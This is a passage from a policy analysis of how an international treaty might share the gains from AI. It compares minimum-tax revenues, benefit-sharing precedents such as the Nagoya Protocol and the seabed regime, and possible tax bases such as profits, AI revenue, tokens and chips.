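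South Korea promised in its trade deal not to discriminate against American companies in digital services policy. Brazil faces a proposed 25% tariff after an investigation that covered digital trade, ethanol, deforestation and other complaints, according to Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026), so it is hard to say how much of the tariff is about digital policy. In April 2026, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said he had further actions on digital trade barriers in draft (Hubacker, 2026, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*).

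US threats have not worked everywhere. France, Italy, Austria, Spain and the United Kingdom have introduced digital taxes, and the EU defended its digital rules when Washington threatened to retaliate against European companies (Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). Canada sends roughly three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so it had far more to lose than France. Most user countries are much smaller than either, but some sell little to the United States, so tariffs would hurt them less.

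### The empty chair at the UN

The United States also left the UN tax talks in early 2025. ICRICT wants the other countries to continue without the United States, an approach it calls "Multilateralism Minus One". It points out that Asian and Pacific countries formed a large trade pact after the United States abandoned an earlier one, and that more than 50 countries now use a substitute for the WTO's blocked appeals body.

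These precedents are less encouraging for taxing AI than for trade. The remaining members of a trade agreement can still benefit from trading with one another, but much of the income from AI belongs to companies from the absent country. If the United States does not join the UN protocol, a user country whose tax treaty with it prevents taxing an American company's chatbot income still could not tax that income.

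The United States has tax treaties with only four African countries. The others can tax American AI services now if they are willing to risk retaliation. A UN treaty might make such taxes easier to defend politically, but it could not guarantee much protection from retaliation. ICRICT notes that the United States threatened countries with trade sanctions if they voted for a climate agreement on shipping. In October 2025 governments postponed that vote by a year.

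### What might bring a host country in

The side-by-side arrangement suggests that the United States, which has two minimum taxes of its own, objects less to such taxes than to foreign governments using them on American companies. An AI treaty could therefore offer a reciprocal exemption. The contribution-floor clause would do this by letting other countries collect from a host's AI companies only if the host paid too little. The exemption would depend on whether the money arrived, a test that leaves less room for generous interpretation than "material risk". But the United States would be harder to persuade than it was in 2026, because that exemption did not require it to pay anyone.

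Host governments may also want more revenue for themselves. The United States has pensions and healthcare to pay for, and a common tax floor would make it safer to raise its corporate rate, as Clausing proposes. This makes a floor more plausible under a different administration, but it gives host governments no reason to share the revenue with other countries.

Market access is the most direct form of pressure, and so far the United States has used it better than anyone else. ICRICT argues that global supply chains limit this power, because a government that hurts a country its companies depend on also hurts those companies, and cites China's threat to restrict rare earths as an example. The argument applies to countries that control something scarce or have a very large market, but much less to a small country that depends on foreign AI.

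A safety bargain might give small countries more to offer. If the United States restricted dangerous AI development at home, the restrictions would achieve little as long as companies could move the work to a data centre in a country without them. Even a poor country's agreement to enforce the restrictions would therefore be worth paying for, and the payments could continue each year as long as the country let inspectors in. The bargain would work only if host governments took the danger seriously enough to accept limits themselves, and if the new rules didn't become a way for other countries to demand money by threatening to take in risky projects.

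Any of these bargains would have to deal with the rivalry between the two main hosts, the United States and China. American politicians attacked the 2021 deal for harming American companies' competitiveness, and China attacked the American exemption as unfair. Neither country is likely to charge its own AI companies for other countries' benefit while its rival's companies pay nothing. A treaty could be written to take effect only after both had ratified it, but that would give each a veto.

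## Does the money reach other countries?

Even if the host countries accepted a floor, AI companies might pay more tax without any of it leaving the countries that already tax them. A treaty can raise more tax without moving money between countries, and vice versa. The global minimum tax was designed mainly to raise tax, but it has also moved a good deal of money, mostly to places once known as tax havens.

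### Where a top-up payment goes

Suppose an AI group owes $100 of top-up tax on profits booked in a low-tax country. The group has its headquarters in Germany, engineers in France, and ten million subscribers but no subsidiary in Kenya.

| What governments have adopted | Who collects the $100 | Kenya's share |
|---|---|---|
| The low-tax country has a domestic top-up tax | The low-tax country | 0 |
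| It does not, but Germany applies the parent-country rule | Germany | 0 |
| Neither collects, and others apply the backstop rule | France and other backstop countries where the group has staff or assets | 0 |

Kenya has a domestic top-up tax, but it applies only to profits booked in Kenya, and this group books none there. Opening a small sales office would hardly help. If the office had 1% of the group's staff in backstop countries and no physical assets, Kenya would get 50 cents in the last case, regardless of how many subscribers it had. Even that would require Kenya to adopt the backstop, which it has not done.

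### Who has gained so far

Ireland expects the 15% rate to raise €5 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Multinationals paid an extra €1 billion in July 2026 as the rate took effect, according to The Irish Times' *Multinationals paid additional €1bn in July* (2026). Corporate tax receipts reached a record €10.8 billion in November, which The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) links to both the new rate and tech earnings.

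Guernsey's officials had forecast between £10 million and £40 million a year. *Company tax receipts expected to far exceed early estimates* (Fallaize, 2026) reports that they now expect £88 million for 2025, £84 million for 2026 and £79 million for 2027. The total of £251 million is about a tenth less than three years at the full baseline of £93 million a year, because officials allow for some companies moving away. These are still estimates, and Charles Parkinson, who runs the island's treasury, asked colleagues not to treat the money as "cash in our pocket" (Fallaize, 2026, *Parkinson is vindicated by revised Pillar Two estimates*). But the new figures are more credible than the old ones because officials had Jersey's first actual receipts to work from.

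Bermuda's first receipts from its new corporate income tax were $279 million, against a forecast of $187.5 million. The government projects $753.2 million for 2026–27, more than a third of all its revenue (Government of Bermuda's *Budget Press Conference Remarks* (2026)). Jersey has published less, but its government estimated in 2024 that a new tax on the island's largest companies would raise £52 million a year, according to ITV's *New tax on Jersey's largest companies could raise £67m* (2024).

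Dividing these sums by approximate populations gives a sense of their size.

| Place | Yearly revenue | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Bermuda | $753 million (projected, 2026–27) | $11,800 |
| Guernsey | £88 million (estimated, tax year 2025) | £1,350 |
| Ireland | €5 billion (expected, 2027) | €910 |
| Jersey | £52 million (2024 estimate) | £500 |

The money benefits the islands' own residents. Bermuda is repaying $605 million of public debt and cutting payroll tax for workers, and Guernsey can put off a new sales tax by a year. Guernsey's government also plans a fund to help the island "remain competitive", so some of the revenue may go back into attracting the same kind of business.

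The windfalls may shrink. Bermuda's premier warned that 2025 might be the high point, partly because the island's tax credits will take effect, and Parkinson expects two or three good years before companies adapt. So far, fewer than 10% of multinationals are leaving Guernsey because of the tax, Parkinson told the Financial Times in an article excerpted in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026). John Vella, a tax specialist at Oxford, cautioned in the same article that companies would want to wait and see how the rules work in practice.

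The tax lawyer Andrew Leahey argues in a column, which Speck also quotes, that the minimum tax should be judged by whether multinationals pay more in total and have less reason to shift profits, not by how much offshore centres collect. This is a fair test of a rule against undercutting, and the tax can pass it even if offshore centres receive windfalls. But the test doesn't show how much revenue a country like Malawi gets.

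### What poorer countries can expect

The OECD tells developing countries that they will gain by adopting a domestic top-up tax. Achim Pross, one of its senior tax officials, said in January 2026 that "there's revenue in this", along with a chance to rethink tax incentives and a promise of simpler rules (Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Makes Case for Developing Countries to Adopt Minimum Tax* (2026)).

The argument is strongest for a country that already gives tax holidays, because the company's home government may otherwise collect much of the tax that the holiday waives. The African Tax Administration Forum (ATAF), which represents the continent's tax authorities, gives its members the same advice. In a technical assessment quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Global Tax Redo Leaves Africa Still Vulnerable to Revenue Loss* (2026), it says the American exemption has not changed the risk that "tax that belongs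 to ATAF member countries will be collected by another country". This risk is plausible even for American companies, since the United States still applies its own minimum tax to their foreign profits.

Critics reply that most developing countries have little to top up. South Centre's *The GloBE Rules* (2023) points out that a domestic top-up tax reaches profits already attributed to the country, which it could have taxed anyway. If a multinational has moved its Kenyan profits to an Irish subsidiary, Ireland has the first right to the top-up. South Centre therefore expected the tax to benefit mainly conduit countries, which charge low rates to attract other countries' profits. *Back to the Future* (Dean, Ryu and Lopez-Flores, 2025) goes further and argues that the minimum tax mostly lets rich countries tax profits that belong in poorer ones.

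OECD estimates support the critics' point about the tax base. About 74% of profits in investment hubs are taxed below 15%, compared with 28% in high-income countries and only 19% in developing ones (RegFollower). The OECD's revenue forecasts are less uneven than these shares suggest. In early 2024 it predicted that corporate tax revenue would rise by 3.6% to 7.8% in developing economies, 5.1% to 8% in developed ones and 14% to 34% in hubs (Bailiwick Express). But developing economies have a much smaller base, so a similar percentage increase brings them much less money, and the OECD has since cut its global forecast. Reitz (2023), whose estimate of total revenue overlaps with the first-year result, also found that the gains would go disproportionately to high-income economies and investment hubs.

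Estimates for individual countries vary widely. A World Bank study summarised in Codera's *Tax Revenue Potential of a 15% Domestic Minimum Tax* puts South Africa's gain at 0.3% of corporate income tax, or roughly a billion rand. South Africa's Treasury had provisionally forecast eight billion rand for 2026–27. South Africa is one of Africa's richest economies, yet even the Treasury's figure comes to only about $7 per resident.

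For low-income countries, only a rough upper limit is possible. Tax Justice Network's *The 500 billion dollar decision for the world* (2026) estimates that taxing multinationals where they do business would bring these countries another $4 billion a year, more than quintupling what they now collect from them. They must therefore collect less than $1 billion a year now. If the minimum tax raised that by half, which is a generous assumption, they would gain less than $500 million a year, or about 70 cents for each of their roughly 700 million people. Most of them have adopted none of the rules, so the actual gain is presumably close to zero.

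The critics' alternative has a similar but milder problem. Low-income countries would gain $4 billion, or about $6 per person, while lower-middle-income countries would gain $61 billion, or roughly $20 per person. The sample covers only about 65% of multinational profits, so these amounts may be too low. A later study puts the worldwide gain at $394 billion a year, and Tax Justice Network's *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026) names the EU and the United Kingdom as the biggest winners. Any rule that divides taxing rights by economic activity will give little to places with little activity. It may be the right rule for Kenya or India, but a meaningful sum for Malawi or Chad probably has to come from a transfer.

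Host countries have occasionally given up revenue on purpose. Dean and colleagues recount that after the First World War, the United States began crediting its companies' foreign taxes dollar for dollar, just as those companies were investing heavily in Europe's recovery. Because Europe had American businesses to tax, its governments could collect revenue at the US government's expense. Critics complained that the United States was giving its revenue away, but the credit was politically easier than cancelling European debts.

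### Sharing the profits from plants and genes

Governments have already written treaties specifically to share gains from technology. The Nagoya Protocol, adopted in 2010, covers genetic resources, such as a plant that a drug company wants to study. The company must get permission from the country that provides the plant and agree on terms for sharing any benefits. The obligation to share is binding, but the protocol sets no minimum, so a contract could promise 5% of sales, a training course, or a copy of the research.

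The protocol also requires each party to take "appropriate, effective and proportionate" measures to ensure that companies doing research in its territory obtained their material legally, and to designate at least one checkpoint. The European Union did this in a 2014 regulation that makes companies declare compliance when they receive research funding and when they finish developing a product, and keep records for 20 years after they stop using the material. Other parties have done much less, and the United States is not a party. By late 2025, according to the Indian government, only 34 countries had issued any of the certificates that are supposed to prove legal access, and India had issued more than half of the total.

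Nobody keeps a complete account of the money. The better-known successes are modest. For example, South Africa's rooibos tea industry agreed in 2019 to pay Khoi and San communities 1.5% of the price farmers receive, and the first transfer, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand (about $700,000). This is a meaningful sum for the communities, and it arrives because a levy on a crop's price is easy to calculate and the entire industry pays it.

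Under an earlier contract, Ethiopia gave a small Dutch company access to varieties of teff, a grain, in 2005 in return for royalties and a share of its profits. Ethiopia had received about €4,000 by the time the company went bankrupt in 2009, as Regine Andersen and Tone Winge of Norway's Fridtjof Nansen Institute documented. Businesses linked to the same directors went on selling teff products, but Ethiopia had no contract with them. Under an AI treaty that charged a share of profits, a company could likewise report no profit, or its valuable assets could move to a company that never signed.

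The Nagoya Protocol's largest gap opened when researchers could download a plant's genetic sequence from a public database instead of obtaining the plant itself. They don't need anyone's permission to do this, and they often don't know which country the sequence came from. Governments responded in 2024 with the Cali Fund, a common pool. They ask companies that depend on such data to pay into it instead of negotiating with each country. The fund covers large companies in pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant breeding and several other industries, including AI services that use genetic data.

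The suggested payment is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. An AI drug-discovery company with revenue of $1 billion and profit of $200 million would pay $2 million based on profit or $1 million based on revenue. Paying on revenue is cheaper for any company with a profit margin above 10%. A company making a loss would owe nothing if it chose to pay on profit. At least half the money should support indigenous peoples and local communities.

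These rates are about as precise as anyone could hope for in an AI treaty, but the decision says only that companies "should" pay and invites governments to encourage them. Estimates made around the time of the talks suggested that the fund could raise about $1 billion a year. It opened in February 2025, and its first contribution was $1,000 from a start-up called TierraViva AI. By the end of that year, it had received far less than $1 billion. Companies that pay are at a disadvantage to rivals that don't, as they would be under the Windfall Clause.

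Compulsory payments raise little money if companies can avoid triggering them. Under the plant treaty that took effect in 2004, a company owes 0.77% of sales if it breeds a crop from the shared seed collections and then restricts others from using that crop for research and breeding. Breeding takes years, and companies can often use other seeds. The first substantial compulsory payment, about $119,000, came in 2018. Government donations have kept the treaty's fund going.

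### Vaccines in exchange for viruses

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices.

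Those percentages are in the main text, but the system also needs an annex that settles who must sign contracts, when, and what they owe outside a pandemic. The World Health Assembly gave negotiators until May 2026 to finish the annex. No country can join the agreement until the annex is adopted, and 60 countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. As of late 2026, it is not in force, and no country can claim any doses under it. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, has left the WHO.

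An older arrangement for influenza is more encouraging. Since 2011, vaccine makers and other companies that use the WHO's network of flu laboratories have been expected to contribute a combined $28 million a year, half the network's estimated cost. They have paid most of it. Manufacturers that receive pandemic flu samples also sign contracts promising a share of future vaccines or other help. The sum is small, but the companies keep paying each year, largely because they want future virus samples and there are few companies to collect from.

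User countries have no obvious equivalent of the flu sample to bargain with. They supply data and customers, but an AI company that has already copied the data does not need to ask for it again. Future access to a large market or to new public records, such as health data, might give them leverage, but to use it, each country would have to withhold something its own people could use.

### The seabed, where nobody has paid yet

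The UN law of the sea declares minerals on the deep ocean floor "the common heritage of mankind". Governments wrote the rules in 1982, before anyone had mined there commercially, hoping to settle the shares before there were profits. Companies must get a contract from the International Seabed Authority, which is supposed to collect royalties and distribute them fairly, with particular attention to developing countries.

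Rich countries refused to join on the original terms, so a 1994 agreement removed terms including the duty to transfer mining technology. The United States still did not ratify. More than thirty years later, the Authority has issued about 30 exploration contracts, but no commercial mining has begun, and members have argued for years over a mining code and the royalty rate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law, and a company applied within days. If the company mines under an American permit alone, the Authority may receive nothing from the first profits.

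Article 82 of the same treaty may be the closest thing to a contribution floor already in force. When a country extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore, it must pay a share of the output's value for distribution to other parties. The government owes the money and can decide how to raise it. Payments start at 1% in the sixth year of production and rise by a point a year to 7%. For a field producing $1 billion of oil a year, the government would owe nothing for five years, $10 million in the sixth, and $70 million a year from the twelfth.

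Article 82 has a fixed rate, a base that is hard to hide, and a grace period that lets investors recover their costs. An AI treaty could copy all of this, including the gross-value base, which avoids the teff problem. But Article 82 is untested, because no country has yet made a payment under it. Canada may be the first, if the Bay du Nord oil project off Newfoundland goes ahead, and Canadian officials have already had to consider whether the federal or provincial government would pay.

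### Promises by rich countries

In 1970 the UN General Assembly said each rich country would "exert its best efforts to reach a minimum net amount" of aid equal to 0.7% of its national output by the middle of the decade. Despite the word "minimum", this was only a duty to try, and the United States never accepted the target. In 2024 rich countries gave about $212 billion, or 0.33% of their income, and four of them (Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden) reached 0.7%. If all of them had, the total would have been about $450 billion.

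The United Kingdom tried to bind itself by writing the target into law in 2015. It met the target every year until 2020, then cut aid to 0.5% of national income, and it plans to reach 0.3% in 2027. The law is still in force, but the only consequence of missing the target is that a minister must explain why to parliament. The law seems to have helped while the main parties agreed on the goal, but it did not prevent cuts once a government wanted the money for something else.

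The TRIPS agreement imposes a firmer-sounding duty. Under Article 66.2, developed countries "shall provide incentives" to their companies and institutions to encourage technology transfer to the least developed countries. The article sets no minimum size for the incentives and does not require that any technology arrive. Since 2003, developed countries have had to report what they do to comply. Suerie Moon, a global health researcher, examined 292 programmes reported between 1999 and 2007 and found that only about a fifth involved technology transfer aimed specifically at the least developed countries. Many of the others were ordinary aid or were open to all developing countries. No government has brought a WTO case over Article 66.2, although the WTO could in principle hear one. Such a case would be hard to win because a weak incentive still counts as an incentive.

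A duty for host countries to "encourage" AI companies to serve poor countries would probably have the same result. Governments would relabel existing programmes, and the United States could report its scheme to export complete AI packages as benefit sharing.

### Setting aside a tenth of the top-up tax

If governments want to use existing revenue, the minimum tax is an obvious source. A treaty that earmarked 10% of the first-year revenue reported by Thomas would have raised €7.9 billion to €10.9 billion (about $9 billion to $12.4 billion) for low-income countries.

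| 10% of first-year top-up revenue | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| As a share of all aid from rich countries in 2024 | 4% | 6% |
| As a share of their direct aid to the least developed countries in 2024 ($35 billion) | 26% | 35% |
| Per person in low-income countries | $13 | $18 |

In countries where average income is below about $1,200 per person, a family of five would get $65 to $90 a year. Malawi, with about 22 million people, would receive $280 million to $390 million. On the estimate above, this is at least twice what low-income countries would gain from taxing multinationals where they do business, even though governments would be sharing only a tenth of a much smaller pool. But it would not make up for recent aid cuts. In mid-2025 the OECD expected aid to fall by 9% to 17% that year, or $19 billion to $36 billion.

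The cost would fall on the governments that collect the tax. Ireland would owe €500 million in 2027, more than half of the roughly €810 million it budgeted for its own aid programme in 2025. It would be tempted to count this payment as part of that aid, so the treaty would need the same rule on maintaining other aid that applies to the contribution floor. The United States has no top-up tax under these rules, so it would owe nothing unless the treaty also counted US minimum taxes.

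An earmark would preserve the incentive that makes the minimum tax work. A low-tax country that collects $100 and passes on $10 is still $90 better off than if it let another government collect the tax. But it could keep the full $100 by staying out of the treaty. Other governments could respond by crediting only 90% of a non-member's top-up tax, so that its companies owed the remaining 10% elsewhere and had a reason to complain. That would not work for American groups, because governments have agreed not to apply to them the rules that would collect the remaining 10%.

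These figures cover all large multinationals, not just AI companies. If AI companies paid a tenth of the world's top-up tax, their share of the earmark would be $1.30 to $1.80 per person. That amount would grow only with the profits they book in places where they are taxed below 15%.

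## Can the gains from AI be defined and measured for a treaty?

The global minimum tax does not require companies to report how much of their profit comes from AI, so nobody can say how much of the tax's revenue comes from AI. A treaty on AI gains would need that profit figure or a substitute. Governments would also have to measure it the same way, because a country that counts less of the gains than its neighbours can meet the treaty's minimum on paper while collecting less money.

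Negotiators could choose among at least five bases: all the profits of large companies, profits above a normal return, revenue from AI services, tokens processed, and computing capacity. An invented company shows how much the choice matters. It has revenue of $100 billion a year, of which $40 billion comes from AI services and the rest from advertising and ordinary software. Its profit is $30 billion, and a normal return of 10% on its $150 billion of assets would be $15 billion. Its models process 20 quadrillion tokens a year, at an average price of $2 per million, on two million chips worth $60 billion. The company books all its profit and keeps all its chips in its host country but makes half of its AI sales in user countries.

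At the rates below, the company owes $3 billion whichever of the five bases is used. Each country taxes the profits the company books there, its sales to customers there, the tokens those customers use, or the chips located there.

| Base | Rate | Host country gets | User countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| All profits | 10% | $3 billion | 0 |
| Profits above a normal return | 20% | $3 billion | 0 |
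| AI revenue | 7.5% | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Tokens | 15 cents per million | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Computing capacity | $1,500 per chip | $3 billion | 0 |

The bases also respond differently when the company's circumstances change. The next table shows the total tax, in billions of dollars, after four separate changes:

- The company moves half its chips to a country outside the treaty, along with a normal return of $3 billion on them.
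- It moves half its profit to a subsidiary outside the treaty that owns its patents.
- It adopts a new tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, which makes each token twice as long. It doubles the price per token to match.
- It spends an extra $40 billion on research and makes a loss of $10 billion.

| Base | Chips move | Profit moves | Longer tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All profits | 2.7 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
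| Profits above a normal return | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| AI revenue | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tokens | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Computing capacity | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

### Profits

Profits are the easiest base to check, because large companies already publish audited accounts and the minimum tax starts from them. The main way to cheat is to move profits elsewhere, and a tax on profits above a normal return is especially vulnerable to this. After the company moves $15 billion away, the remaining $15 billion is no more than a normal return on the assets it has left, so it owes nothing under that tax. Calculating the tax from the group's worldwide accounts, as the contribution floor would, keeps both taxes at $3 billion.

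A tax on excess profit also requires countries to agree on what return is normal and which assets count. For example, a treaty could set a 20% tax on profit above a 10% return on assets. If a company then bought a rival for $50 billion and the whole price counted as an asset, the company's untaxed allowance would grow by $5 billion. Its tax would fall by $1 billion, before counting the rival's own profits.

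Neither a general profit tax nor an excess-profit tax collects anything from a company in a loss-making year, but a general profit tax can capture gains from the use of open-weight models. If a bank downloads one and spends less on staff, its profit rises, and its own country can tax that profit. Taxes on AI-specific bases might miss this gain, and an excess-profit tax would capture it only if the bank were already very profitable.

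### Revenue from AI services

A country where AI services are used can check the seller's revenue by comparing its invoices with what local businesses deduct. Revenue is also hard to shift to another country, because customers stay where they are. But a revenue tax, like the UN protocol's tax on gross fees, still applies when the company makes a loss, so a $3 billion tax would turn a $10 billion loss into a $13 billion one.

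Bundling is the obvious way to cheat, and it would also weaken a contribution floor. If the company reports half of its AI revenue as software revenue, the tax falls to $1.5 billion. The tax base also excludes the $60 billion of other sales, no matter how much AI improves the advertising.

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), a survey of AI taxes, Faivre and Cen warn that taxing the AI that companies buy would encourage them to develop their own. They add that this may not matter much at a low tax rate, because building a model from scratch is expensive for a company that only uses AI as a tool. This argument is weaker now that a company can download a good open-weight model instead.

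### Tokens

Tokens look like a natural unit of measurement because AI companies already bill by them. In *Position* (March 2026), Irwin, Wu and Barez call for research on a token tax, which AI companies would pay as a percentage of what they charge for tokens. The tax would apply only to companies above a revenue threshold and only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt.

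The main argument made for a token tax, for countries without much computing power, is that the revenue goes to the place where people use the model. Greece or Argentina could collect it even if the model ran in an American data centre. This is an advantage over a tax on servers, but it comes from taxing the sale rather than from counting tokens. A tax on AI revenue has the same advantage and needs simpler records.

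The exemption for business use would also cost user countries a lot. If businesses made 80% of the invented company's AI purchases in those countries, a 7.5% tax there would raise $300 million instead of $1.5 billion. Economists have good reason to support such exemptions, because taxing what businesses buy distorts how they produce things. But the exemption would also cover companies that replace their staff with AI, and much of user countries' worry is about losing income tax on wages. Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed the reverse, a tax on large-scale corporate use that exempts consumers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

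Steyer would charge a fraction of a cent per unit of data. Another problem with a fixed charge per token is that prices vary enormously and keep falling. Fifteen cents per million tokens equals 7.5% of a $2 price, but 75% of the $0.20 that OpenAI charges for input to GPT-5.6 Luna. The charge would fall hardest on the cheap models that people in poor countries are most likely to use. Charging a percentage of the bill would avoid this, but that is effectively a revenue tax.

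Checking the count is hard too. Only the provider sees everything its model does, including the hidden tokens that some models write while reasoning. It can also cut the same text into tokens in several valid ways. Irwin and colleagues propose three stages of auditing:

1. The cloud company that runs the model compares the reported count with its own records.
2. If that fails, the government charges for the typical number of tokens for that model and language.
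3. As a last resort, auditors get access to the model's inner workings.

Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the first two stages, so for now governments would have to rely on the third, which AI companies would resist most. The first stage is also much less useful when the same company provides the cloud service and develops the AI, as Google does. And there is no bill when a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines. To find such users, they suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and ways to monitor the chips.

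### Computing capacity

Chips and electricity are physical, so a tax on them is easier to check. Data-centre operators know what equipment they have, and utilities already meter their power. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A tax on purchases of computing time would encourage large companies to build their own data centres, so Faivre and Cen suggest taxing internal use as well, with a charge per unit. This tax would also cover open-weight models run in data centres, but not small ones run on laptops.

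A chip tax still needs a good unit. If the company replaced its two million chips with one million that were twice as fast, a charge per chip would raise half as much. A charge per arithmetic operation would avoid this, but it would raise less if engineers found a way to do the same work with fewer operations. Irwin and colleagues see this as a reason to tax tokens instead, because the model would still produce the same number of tokens and replace the same amount of human work. But their tax is a percentage of the bill, so it would also raise less if the company passed the savings on to its customers.

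Governments could also charge companies before they build. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) discusses a proposal to cap the production of computing power and robots, auction permits for it, and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Companies would find this charge harder to evade because they would have to buy the permit first. But a country without data centres would have few permits to sell, so it would benefit only if the treaty pooled the money across countries.

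### What happens when the servers move

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares taxes in a simulated economy that imports its AI, with the United Kingdom in mind. Robots gradually take over routine work and AI takes over office work, on a preset schedule. A foreign company owns the AI and charges local firms a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value produced in the office half of the economy. The fee is pure markup that leaves the country, and local firms deduct it from their profits. Once automation is advanced, the fee is about 13% of national output every year. Competition eliminates the ordinary profit on robots and servers, so corporate tax collects almost nothing.

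In Wossnig's simulation, a 10% levy on AI value recognised in the country raises revenue equal to 3.7% of output, whether 100% or 20% of the servers are located there. Wossnig argues that a tax on local servers would lose four-fifths of its base if that share fell from 100% to 20%, but does not simulate such a tax.

The levy is stable because the model defines its base in a way that does not depend on where the servers are, as Wossnig acknowledges. The result is therefore not evidence of how companies would behave, but it does counter the common objection that AI companies could escape any tax by moving their data centres. In a more demanding test, the owner can book the licence fee in another country. As this becomes easier, revenue from a combination of taxes falls from about 7.6% to 5.3% of output. Competition from open-weight models can remove the markup altogether, leaving nothing to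 tax.

The levy can also reduce output. If the foreign owner responds to a levy and a tax on the licence fee by supplying less AI, output settles at about 78% of its untaxed level. Wossnig treats all the figures as illustrative, including this one. The markup is an assumption about a future in which AI companies are very profitable, and the model leaves out tax treaties, the global minimum tax and trade retaliation. A tax office would also find the levy's base harder to measure than sales, because value added depends on costs as well.

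Growiec and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about which tax base will last. In their framework, a company can copy AI software onto any suitable hardware. Once AI can do all essential work, software is plentiful and the chips and robots that run it are scarce. The owners of physical capital then receive almost all income, and a token tax eventually raises almost nothing. They think a token tax could still reduce inequality in the short run, perhaps by more than a tax on capital.

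The disagreement depends on whether good models or the machines that run them stay scarce. Customers still pay a premium for closed models, which suggests that good models are scarce for now, but the rapid growth of open-weight models suggests that this may not last. If Growiec and colleagues are right, the lasting tax base will be in countries with data centres, and user countries would need an explicit transfer to get any of it. A tax on worldwide excess profits would be a reasonable hedge for user countries, as long as the treaty shared the money, because it would apply to chipmakers as well as model developers.

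### Should a treaty single out AI?

A tax on AI profits alone would require separating them from a company's other profits. Suppose the invented company's AI business has costs of $25 billion, its other businesses have costs of $25 billion, and they share another $20 billion in costs for research, staff and servers. If its accountants divide the shared costs in proportion to revenue, AI bears $8 billion of them and makes a profit of $7 billion. If they divide them in proportion to server use, three-quarters of which is for AI, AI bears $15 billion and makes no profit. Both methods are defensible, and the company would choose the second.

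An AI company is no easier to define. Faivre and Cen ask whether a firm that adapts someone else's model counts as a developer, and whether it matters if the model is open-weight. Companies could make small changes to stay outside any definition. If a treaty taxed all the income of AI companies, they might split their AI work into separate firms. One suggestion in the survey is to charge the AI tax to any firm that advertises an AI product. This would discourage firms from exaggerating their use of AI, but a firm could avoid the tax by calling its product "smart" instead.

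Many tax specialists would rather not try to define and measure the gains from AI. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asks in Bloomberg Government's article, "What counts as one robot?" He points out that governments can still tax income and consumption, whatever technology produces them. The IMF and Brookings also prefer broader taxes, according to Wossnig. About 170 countries already have a value-added tax, and Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation suggests extending it to digital services it does not yet cover.

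A user country can do that without a treaty. But businesses usually reclaim value-added tax, and consumers bear much of the rest, so the tax is a poor way to get a share of a foreign company's profit. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that governments need something new even if AI is nothing special, because corporate tax already works badly for large multinationals.

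A treaty could avoid defining the gains from AI by taxing all of a company's profits above a high threshold. With a 20% tax on profits above a normal return, the invented company would owe $3 billion however its accountants divided the shared costs. The treaty could then distribute the money according to where the company's customers are, much as Amount A would have done, without anyone having to decide which sales involved AI. If half of all the company's sales were in user countries, those countries would get $1.5 billion.

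This seems the strongest of the options for a treaty, but it gives up some of the original aim. Drug and oil companies with similar profits would have to pay too, so their home governments might oppose the treaty. It would also miss small gains spread across many ordinary firms and, like any profit tax, raise nothing from a loss-making AI company.

### How much AI would have to produce

Whatever the base, a treaty can share only what AI actually earns. In a paper first released in May 2025 and since revised, Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, estimates how productive AI would have to be before it could fund broad payments to the public. The threshold, γ*, is how many times as productive as existing automation AI must be at the tasks that machines can do, which the model puts at 42% of all tasks. In simplified form,

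γ* = k × [b / (Θ(1 − c))]^0.66

Here b is the cost of the payments as a share of GDP, Θ is the share of AI income that the government captures, and c is the share that goes to running costs. The constant k covers everything else, such as the size of the capital stock.

For the United States, Nayebi sets the cost of payments (b) at 11% of GDP, enough for $12,000 a year per adult, the government's share of AI income (Θ) at its current 14.5%, and c at 60%. This gives a threshold of about 5.6. The threshold would fall to 3.2 if the government captured 33% of AI income, or to 3.3 if it kept its current share but the payments cost only 5% of GDP. Nayebi assumes that AI creates no new kinds of work and does not predict when AI will reach any of these levels.

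The same formula gives 3.5 for Japan, 5.0 for Singapore and 7.7 for the United Arab Emirates, but these results use official tax rates in place of Θ and American values for everything else. They also leave out what Singapore and Abu Dhabi earn from their public investment funds. To measure Θ properly, a government would have to divide its revenue from AI by the income that AI generates, which again raises the problem of defining AI.

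Nayebi thinks countries that import AI should worry less about their headline tax rate than about whether companies can book the profits elsewhere. If such a country captured only 5% of AI income, and everything else matched the United States, its threshold would be about 11. A treaty that raised its share to the US level of 14.5% would cut the threshold roughly in half. But in a country where average income is $1,200, payments worth 11% of GDP would come to only about $130 per person.
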